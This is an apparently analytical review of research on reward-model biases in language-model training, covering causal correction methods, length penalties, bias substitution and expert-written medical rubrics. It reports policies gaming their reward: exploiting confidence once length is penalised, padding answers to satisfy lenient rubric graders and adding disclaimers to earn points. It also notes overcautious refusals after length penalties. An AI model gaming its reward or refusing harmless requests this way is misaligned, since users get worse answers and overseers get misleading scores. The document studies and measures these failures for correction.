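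The penalty can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, the researchers arranged the training data so that mentions of a topic, such as comedy, coincided with positive reviews. The conditional version reduced the resulting bias for comedy from 20.1 to 8.0. But across three such topics, the policy's accuracy on reviews that mentioned them fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional version left more of the bias but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy to at least 97%. Developers would therefore have to try both versions and check accuracy as well as bias.

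Either version works only on features that somebody has named.

### Editing answers along their causal attributes

CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), the method of Srivastava and colleagues, needs only the causal features. That list should be much shorter, since only a few things make an answer about a headache good, while countless others make no difference. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers and names five attributes that matter for judging answers to it, such as accuracy and completeness. For each attribute, it lists five elements that would raise or lower it.
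2. The language model rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to make one attribute at a time worse. The instructions tell it to leave everything else unchanged.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. The developers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. In one case, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play accompany a question about standards for connecting computers.
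5. They discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently, then train on the rest together with the original pairs.

The first four steps multiply the original 60,000 preference pairs by about 21, and filtering reduces the total to about 3.5 times the original number.

One edited pair might consist of a medical answer and a copy without its urgent-care warning, with the original labelled as better. A tie might pair a question about tax returns with two answers about headaches, one long and technical, the other short and plain. Neither answers the question, so the reward model learns that length and vocabulary don't raise the score by themselves. Nobody has to list length or vocabulary as spurious for this to work. However, the ties teach this only for irrelevant answers, and the method relies on the model applying it to relevant ones too.

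The loss has one part for each kind of pair, where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores:

loss = Σ over preference pairs of −log sigmoid(Δ) + λ × Σ over ties of −½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

The first part is the usual loss, where Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. In the second part, each tie contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.81 if they differ by one point and 1.55 if they differ by three. The printed formula has a minus sign before λ, but according to the paper's text, the second part should bring the difference close to zero, which requires a plus. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

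An earlier version of the paper gives a theoretical reason for listing causes. In a simplified model with k causal attributes, s spurious ones and m edited pairs, Srivastava and colleagues find that the part of the error that depends on the amount of data is proportional to

√(log(k + s) / m)

With five causal attributes, increasing the number of spurious ones from 10 to 1,000 raises this by only about 60%. The result assumes that edits are perfect and that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. The medical example violates the second assumption, because adding a warning makes an answer longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can change spurious ones too, and they use the ties partly to correct for this.

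### CROME's gains and losses

The main comparison is with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that needs no list and adds training pairs containing answers to other questions. All three start from the language model Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each picks the better answer:

| Test | Ordinary model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
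| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 20 tokens shorter | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| New pairs like the training pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

The result for shorter correct answers is the most direct evidence that CROME reduces the bias towards length. CROME also scores higher than RRM (83.2% against 67.7%) when the correct answer is shorter by at least 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some of these short correct answers are probably refusals of dangerous requests, so part of the gain may come from better judgement about safety.

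These figures come from models that read both answers together and pick one. Most policy training uses a reward model that scores each answer separately. For that type, the RewardBench averages were 79.1 for the ordinary model, 83.5 for RRM and 85.5 for CROME, though CROME was 3.3 points worse than RRM on hard chat comparisons. CROME's lead also shrank to 1.1 points when the models that compare two answers were built on Qwen2.5-7B, and to about 1.8 points when they used better preference data. The amount of data doesn't explain the lead, because giving RRM 50% more pairs left its average at 82.6.

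CROME beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points on reWordBench's reworded answers and did better on 21 of 23 transformations. More than half of that average came from three transformations that add jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The gain on paraphrases was 5.6 points.

The largest loss was 31.1 points, when the researchers appended the worse program to the better one and vice versa. The added code never runs, so the ranking shouldn't change. The models that score answers separately did worse than RRM on seven of the 23 transformations, and lost 18.9 points on one that adds "bad" as a comment to lines of code. These weaknesses differ between models. CROME gained 19.8 points on the appended code when it was built on Qwen2.5-7B, so developers can't assume a reward model trained this way is robust to a particular change without testing it.

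### Training without a list

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A second scorer, the adversary, tries to predict the preference labels from the second part, while training changes the representation to make the adversary fail. The two parts together must still allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation, which gives information that the reward doesn't use a place to go. The loss is

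loss = preference loss + a × I₁ + b × reconstruction error + c × I₂ − d × adversary's loss

I₁ and I₂ are penalties on the amount of information in each part, and a, b, c and d are weights. The adversary's own objective is to minimize its loss.

CausalRM picked the better answer in 85.6% of pairs on mathematics problems unlike those in training, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary model and 72.5% for those trained with the best rival method. In a dialogue dataset, Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. This lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 points, but CausalRM's by only 1.7.

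It is unclear why CausalRM ignored the phrase so well. It learns what is causal only from the preference labels, and the adversary removes whatever predicts those labels from the second part. The planted phrase predicted them strongly. Length would too if annotators like long answers, and nothing in the loss marks length as spurious. The limit on information may have helped CausalRM ignore the phrase, but developers have little reason to expect it to do the same for technical vocabulary.

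DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues developed, gives each preference pair a weight in training. It simplifies the surface of the chosen answer, for example its formatting, wordiness or tone, and measures how much this changes the answer's lead over the rejected one:

- s = average change in the lead + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference
- weight = the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s

If removing the headings and bold type from an answer reduces its lead from 1.0 to 0.6, then s is 0.4 and the pair counts for 60% of its normal weight. With Qwen3-4B, this weighting raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% and left accuracy on the Easy ones almost unchanged (91.3% and 91.1%). The correction for length in *Patterning in Practice*, by contrast, lost much of the accuracy on Easy comparisons. The weights have to change as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated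 them only once, before training, overall accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%.

DynaCF still relies partly on a list, since its editing rules reflect the researchers' view of what is superficial. For mathematics and code, an automatic check ensures that edits preserve numbers and other key elements. But a rule that shortened a medical answer could delete a warning. The reward model would be right to lower the answer's score, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign of a shortcut and give the pair less weight.

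Lu and colleagues also don't use a list of features. Their training loss includes a measure of how well an answer matches the prompt's intent. Adding it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM in the same study. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because the right response to a dangerous request often departs from what the user intended. Accuracy could fall for the same reason when a patient asks for antibiotics to treat a cold.

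### How much the causal list contributes

CROME works fairly well without the ties. A version trained only on the original pairs and the edits along listed attributes scored about 2 points lower on RewardBench, entirely because of the hard chat comparisons, and about 1 point higher on reworded answers. The edits therefore account for most of the improvement. But they add information that isn't in the list of attributes, because the language model needs the correct answer to make an answer more accurate.

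This makes it difficult to interpret what happened when Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B. The RewardBench average fell from 87.8 to 85.2, and the average on reworded answers fell from 73.1 to 67.9. Gemma wrote both the attribute lists and the edits, so either could explain the drop. The two models' lists were similar. On a sample of 50 questions, two other language models judged that 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes matched on average. The quality of the edits may well have mattered more, though two lists can name the same attribute and still differ on what improves it.

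Each reward model scored higher on RewardBench than the language model that had supplied its lists and edits. Gemini scored 85.0 and Gemma 83.0 when they judged the answers directly. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that CROME does more than copy its teacher's preferences. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teachers, because they judged without any list of attributes and had not been trained on the 60,000 preference pairs.

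Another experiment replaced the causal attributes with five that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. Srivastava and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly and take this as evidence that causal attributes matter. The chart appears to show a gap of 4.6 points, which would put the model with the spurious list at about 83.2. That would still be 2 points better than the ordinary model, so some of CROME's benefit may not depend on having the right attributes.

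The experiment also changed more than the kind of attribute, because CROME usually uses a different list for each question and the spurious list was the same for all of them. A fixed list of causal attributes, such as accuracy and completeness, might also have done worse than lists written for each question. And "formatting" isn't always spurious. For a question that asked for a table of causes of global warming, Gemini's causal list included format, with 15% of the total importance. A cleaner test would compare causal and spurious lists that were either both fixed or both written for each question.

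### Testing lists written by experts

Clinicians' knowledge would matter more for the elements under each attribute name than for the names themselves, since clinicians could probably add little to a name as general as "accuracy". In the global-warming example, Gemini listed "Omission of essential details or context" as something that increases conciseness. If the rewriter followed that advice on a medical answer, it could delete the sentence about a stiff neck. Unless the check caught the omission, training would teach the reward model to prefer the more dangerous answer. A clinician could specify which details the rewriter must keep.

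A better list of attributes would not correct a wrong preference label. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks about intense abdominal pain. The chosen answer suggests gastroparesis, which it calls "silent gas pain", and recommends ibuprofen and perhaps acupuncture. The rejected answer names appendicitis among the possible causes and recommends blood tests and imaging. The researchers say a reward model might favour the rejected answer for its polite opening, which they consider a spurious feature. But a physician might prefer that answer for its content, especially since ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. CROME keeps the original label on every such pair.

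An experiment on the value of experts' lists would have to vary the source of the list separately from the writer of the edits. The RewardBench results so far fill only two cells of the necessary table:

| Source of the list | Gemini writes the edits | Gemma writes the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.8 | Not tested |
| Gemma | Not tested | 85.2 |
| Clinicians | Not tested | Not tested |

Comparing results within a column would show the effect of the list, and within a row the effect of the edits. The questions, number of attributes, level of detail and filtering would have to stay the same throughout. Training on a deliberately spurious list in the same format would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training pairs alone.

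The experiment should also vary how specific the lists are. If a clinician needed two minutes per question, covering 60,000 questions would take 2,000 hours, so in practice clinicians would write one list per topic, such as chest pain or prescription renewal. A language model can write a new list for every question, and that specificity might outweigh its weaker medical knowledge. To separate the effect of specificity from that of medical knowledge, the language model would have to write lists by topic as well as by question.

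General benchmarks are a poor way to measure the result. In one RewardBench prompt, a person in despair asks for emotional support, and the answer marked correct is a refusal to help with advice to talk to a professional. The ordinary model, RRM and CROME all scored an answer with empathy and coping strategies higher. Clinicians might well disagree with the benchmark. The experiment should therefore test the reward models on edited pairs judged by a second group of clinicians who don't know which list produced which model.

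The differences may be small. If clinicians' lists overlapped with a language model's as much as Gemini's did with Gemma's, only one or two attributes in five would be new. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers could make the test more sensitive by choosing questions on which the two lists differ.

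## What policy training does to a corrected reward model

Most of the results for CROME and similar methods come from fixed pairs of answers. A policy in training writes new answers, and a correction that works on the fixed pairs can have side effects on the new ones. For example, if developers stop a reward model from rewarding length, the policy may exploit another feature correlated with length, such as a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this failure.

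### Length and confidence

Suppose a policy's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound. When the policy is uncertain, it adds hedges and qualifications, so longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward model adds 1 point per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of confident tone, although neither improves an answer.

Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the earlier formula for the shift, weight × variance / β, becomes the following when features are correlated:

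shift = covariance matrix × weights / β

With β = 1:

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward (weights 1 and 0.5) | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Length no longer rewarded (weights 0 and 0.5) | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 |

The first policy writes longer answers that sound no more confident than before, so developers who examined it would see only a length problem. Removing the reward for length and training again from the same starting policy fixes that problem, but confidence rises by half a standard deviation. The original reward model also rewarded confidence, but this had no visible effect because the reward for length favoured long answers, which tend to be hedged.

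The change in confidence between the two policies is −(correlation) × (old weight on length) / β, so it doesn't depend on the weight on confidence. If the reward model had ignored confidence, the first policy would have sounded less confident than the starting policy (−0.5) and the second equally confident (0). This rise would also be 0.5 but would be harmless, so developers should compare both policies with the starting policy as well as with each other.

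In this idealised setting, training only changes the probabilities of answers that the starting policy could already write. So any correlation among those answers affects the result, whether it comes from a chain or a common cause.

Rescaling the rewards can make the side effect larger. Removing the reward for length reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.87 to 0.5. Developers often rescale rewards to keep training stable. If they restored the original standard deviation, confidence would rise by 0.87 instead of 0.5.

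### An experiment with length penalties

To test for substitution in a real policy, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, against a reward model from the Skywork family. For each prompt, the training algorithm sampled four answers and shifted the policy towards those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

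with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The researchers trained four policies at each setting, using different random seeds, for 600 steps each. They then tested all twelve on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and on open trivia questions (TriviaQA), where the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages over the four seeds:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
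|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Training without a penalty barely changed it, so the penalty must have caused the rise. The researchers conclude that the policy exploited confidence instead of length, which reduced its factual accuracy. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues had found that reward models favour blunt wrong answers over hedged ones.

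However, average confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence comes from the additional wrong answers. Substitution explains why a policy would sound more confident, but it explains less clearly why the policy would get more trivia questions wrong. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence. They also didn't count refusals, though they consider them an unlikely explanation.

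The strongest penalty was also much larger than the bias it was meant to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. A λ of 4 brought them back to about their original length, with borderline statistically significant changes in confidence and accuracy. The researchers suspect that four seeds were too few to detect the effect. Alternatively, a correction of roughly the right size may do little harm, and the damage at λ = 8 may come mainly from pushing answers well below their original length.

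The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The paper cites work by Miao and colleagues that offers some support. They applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was overcautious refusals. They showed this only with examples and didn't compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

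Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the Llama experiment, although a length penalty could favour responses that endorse a person's behaviour. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. But the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable association with length, so the link depends on how one measures sycophancy.

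### Six possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

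Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to overlook. The policy has improved, so developers have little reason to look for a second feature it now exploits.

The right-hand column counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, so it is broader than its labels suggest. If longer answers had tended to sound more confident, removing the reward for length would have made the policy's answers sound less confident. That change would still count as substitution or contamination in the table, although a developer would probably welcome it.

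The outcome can also depend on whose preferences the correction is fitted to. A correction fitted to human preferences may differ from one fitted to an AI judge's, and the two can fall in different cells of the table.

### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

Developers check a reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the set records the true quality of every answer.

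The proof can be illustrated by adding correctness to the example. Suppose the reward model also rewards correctness, which is now the only thing that determines quality and has no correlation with confidence. Developers remove the reward for length, as before. Now take four starting policies that differ only in how length is correlated with the other two features:

| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
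|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are identical in all four rows, so every score on the audit set is identical too. The outcomes differ because the audit set contains no information about the starting policy. (The published proof uses slightly different numbers.)

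This is a strong argument against relying on public benchmarks, which give a reward model the same score whichever policy it will train. It is a weaker argument against all testing before training, because developers who know their starting policy can build the audit set from its answers. If they also know β, they can weight each answer by e^(score / β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting policy rarely writes.

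Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every difference in score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. Developers can check for this by reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test still gives some indication of how well policy training will turn out. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policy training turned out. CROME's higher accuracy is therefore some evidence that it would train a better policy, but it doesn't show which other features that policy would exploit.

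A companion theorem states that developers can always identify the correct cell of the outcome table if they measure true quality and every listed spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the table sorts outcomes by these quantities. But the quantities are hard to measure. For medical advice, clinicians would have to grade the answers, and their grades might partly reflect approval.

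### Two published corrections under selection

The researchers also re-tested two existing corrections for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how scores vary with length across many answers and subtracts the length-related part from each score. Fein and colleagues remove a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. The researchers used five reward models, with and without each correction, to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, which is a cruder substitute for policy training that takes less compute.

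When the researchers pooled answers to all the general prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best answer only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One model went from mildly favoring longer answers (0.088) to more strongly favoring shorter ones (−0.228).

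The discrepancy can arise when prompts differ. Suppose questions about chest pain get long answers with high scores, and questions about renewing a prescription get short answers with low scores. A correction fitted to the pooled answers would subtract points for length even if the reward model had no length bias within either kind of question. The corrected reward model would then favour the shorter of two answers about chest pain.

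Calibration had mixed effects on answer quality. An AI judge compared the answers picked with and without it, adjusting for length. The answers picked with calibration were significantly worse for two of the five reward models (winning 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons) and significantly better for two others. One of the models that improved was the one whose preference had reversed sharply, so the correlation with length isn't a reliable guide to quality either. On school mathematics, calibration lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

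Fein and colleagues' method improved the results for four of the five reward models on general prompts and worsened them for one, which won only 46.2% of comparisons. Three of the researchers had also worked on that method, and they didn't tune the calibration for each reward model, so the two methods should be compared with some caution. Neither test measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so where quality fell, we can't tell whether substitution or overcorrection was the cause.

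### Thirty published methods

None of the 30 published works that the researchers surveyed reports enough evidence to show that a correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests above. Another twelve report better policies but don't measure the change in every other relevant spurious feature. The remaining thirteen either don't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality or don't measure it.

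A policy trained with CROME, one of the twelve, won 59.9% of comparisons on a general test that adjusts for length, against 52.4% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Its answers were also slightly shorter. In a separate test that picked the best of several answers, CROME led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, is also among the twelve and uses training on edited pairs meant to separate content from length.

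Many of these methods may well be successful corrections, but no surveyed work measured the trained policy's confidence, which the Llama experiment suggests a length correction is likely to affect.

### Which features to watch

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting policy. Its results also suggest two uses for experts' causal graphs, although the paper doesn't discuss such graphs.

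One is to extend the list of features to track. Before correcting for length, developers could look in the graph for everything that affects length, is affected by it or shares a cause with it. Clinicians might draw:

- uncertainty about the diagnosis → hedging → quality
- hedging → length

According to this graph, a length penalty will discourage hedging, so patients with ambiguous symptoms will get worse answers. The graph would also give developers a reason to count urgent-care warnings before and after the correction.

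Experts can also supply causal assumptions that preference data can't. Existing corrections mostly remove a statistical association between score and length. A causal correction would require knowing how length affects quality when everything else stays the same, which takes experiments or strong assumptions. The physicians' claim that length improves answers only through warnings is one such assumption.

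The claim also affects how developers should classify the outcome. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats a feature as spurious if it adds no information about quality once the prompt and the other listed features are known. If warnings aren't listed, length still predicts quality and counts as relevant, but listing them makes length spurious. A correction for confidence that made answers longer would therefore count as substitution only if warnings were listed.

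The size of the side effect depends on how strongly the features are correlated in a particular policy's answers. Clinicians can't say how strong that correlation is, but developers can measure it by sampling from the starting policy. About 60 independent answers from each trained policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in confidence. But results can differ a lot between training runs. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 0.29 to 0.52, so several runs are probably more informative than a larger sample from one.

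If quality falls, developers can apply only part of the correction and retrain the policy. If quality improves at some intermediate strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful, and clinicians could look for it in the answers.

No graph can guarantee that the list is complete, so a clean result on every listed feature rules out substitution only among those features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, whose automated audit the paper cites, tested 17 candidate features on the reward model from the Llama experiment. The reward model favored ten that a strong language model rated as harmful, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A physician would probably have listed invented details but is unlikely to have thought of triple spaces.

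Clinicians' grades for whole answers are unlikely to reveal a contaminated success that involves such an unlisted feature, because the grades would rise even as the policy exploited the feature more.

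## Rubrics written by experts

Clinicians can also write a rubric for each question that lists in advance what a good answer should contain. A language model, the grader, checks an answer against every criterion. The total score serves as the reward, so developers need neither preference pairs nor a trained reward model. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers no program can check.

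### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a patient asks about a headache with fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. A physician might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names meningitis as a possible cause | 8 |
| Tells the patient when to seek urgent care | 7 |
| Recommends consulting a health professional | 3 |
| Uses words a lay reader understands | 2 |
| Gives false medical information | −8 |

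The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, then calculates

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

An answer that meets the first three criteria but uses technical language scores 18/20 = 0.90. If it also contains a false statement, it scores 10/20 = 0.50.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also gives credit for every fault avoided:

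reward = (points for good criteria met + points for faults avoided) / (total points, ignoring minus signs)

The same two answers now score 26/28 = 0.93 and 18/28 = 0.64. The false statement lowers the score by 0.29 instead of 0.40, so the choice of formula affects how strongly training discourages it.

In principle, a rubric rewards only the features it lists, so headings add to the score only if a criterion requires them. But the grader is a language model and can have its own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to study when a policy begins to exploit them.

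### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy and 8% under communication quality.

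Physicians also judged whether particular answers met 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), HealthBench's paper reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and the grader, GPT-4.1. Their own paper, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and finds that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The two papers presumably measure agreement in different ways. The 77.5% agreement in the second is weaker than it seems, because 77% of the verdicts were "met", and two physicians who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in 65% of cases.

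Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. When a question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of it.

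These figures measure how far physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether meeting it makes the answer better. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, comes closer to measuring the latter, with 93.9% agreement between experts that its rubrics are valid. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because the people who wrote and weighted its criteria gave no transparent reason for putting one above another. A causal graph with a documented reason for each arrow would supply part of what is missing, if the experts got the arrows right.

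HealthBench has had two successors in 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria, and MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria, 39% of them penalties. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how much the form of a criterion matters in both. Many criteria award full points for "at least one of the following". When the researchers split these into separate items and regraded the same answers to HealthBench Professional, scores fell by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations affected, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. The original wording may be what the physicians intended, since one good treatment option can be enough.

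### Gains that stronger graders did not confirm

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on medical and scientific questions with machine-written rubrics. In each field, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, for one training run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92.1%. The panel graded Qwen's answers during training, but its grades did not affect the reward.

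With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members judged unmet rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. It also grew for two larger policies trained on medicine with the weak grader.

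On HealthBench, which served as an outside check, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria:

- 36.0% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require both a test and a treatment, and the answer named only the test.
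- 34.6% required a statement that the answer only implied or left out.
- 29.4% required a precise claim, and the answer contained something related or merely on the same topic.

Experts can avoid some grading errors by writing one requirement per criterion, and developers can avoid some by using a better grader. Developers can also monitor these errors during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met.

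### When the rubric leaves faults out

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three leading models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers as follows:

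| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% on errors or content it should avoid. A physician can list the facts that belong in an answer about meningitis, but nobody can list every false statement that might appear beside them. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a causal graph:

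- number of claims → criteria met → score
- number of claims → false claims → quality (lowers it)

The data fit this graph. On a given prompt, the policy's answers that met more of the criteria for required content also tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations.

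The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral either, because their instructions favoured the original model's style. They had to count false claims and score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter accurate one, which may be medically sound. No clinicians compared the answers.

The gap was smaller when the researchers tested the same policy with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. Among prompts where both the rubric scores and the judges without the rubric gave a clear winner, the trained policy scored higher under the rubric in 68%, while the judges preferred the original in 57%. This suggests the physicians' rubrics were better balanced. It doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on them, because this one was trained only on the machine-written rubrics.

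Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of gaps in physicians' rubrics in *When Rubrics Fail*. They paired answers with edited copies that added one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and changed as little else as possible. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and 80.3% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

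Both versions most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half, the original scored higher 59.9% of the time under HealthBench's rubrics and close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, under HealthBench Professional's. The reviewers unanimously agreed that dosage errors and wrong numerical thresholds mattered, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. A correct dose is a causal feature, so a policy trained on such a rubric would often have no incentive to get it right.

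Adding criteria for known types of error helped. On part of HealthBench, the new criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the grader often flagged real studies as fabricated. Checking each claim against search results caught many errors the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right.

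### Asking a causal question about each criterion

A rubric lists signs of quality, while a causal graph also shows which of those signs a writer can produce without the quality. For example, before training, an answer that recommends consulting a health professional may well come from a careful writer, so a criterion that rewards this advice helps identify good answers. Once the advice earns points, the policy can add it to every answer. In the medical training run, the policy went from meeting 25.6% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60.4%, while the judges' safety ratings fell slightly.

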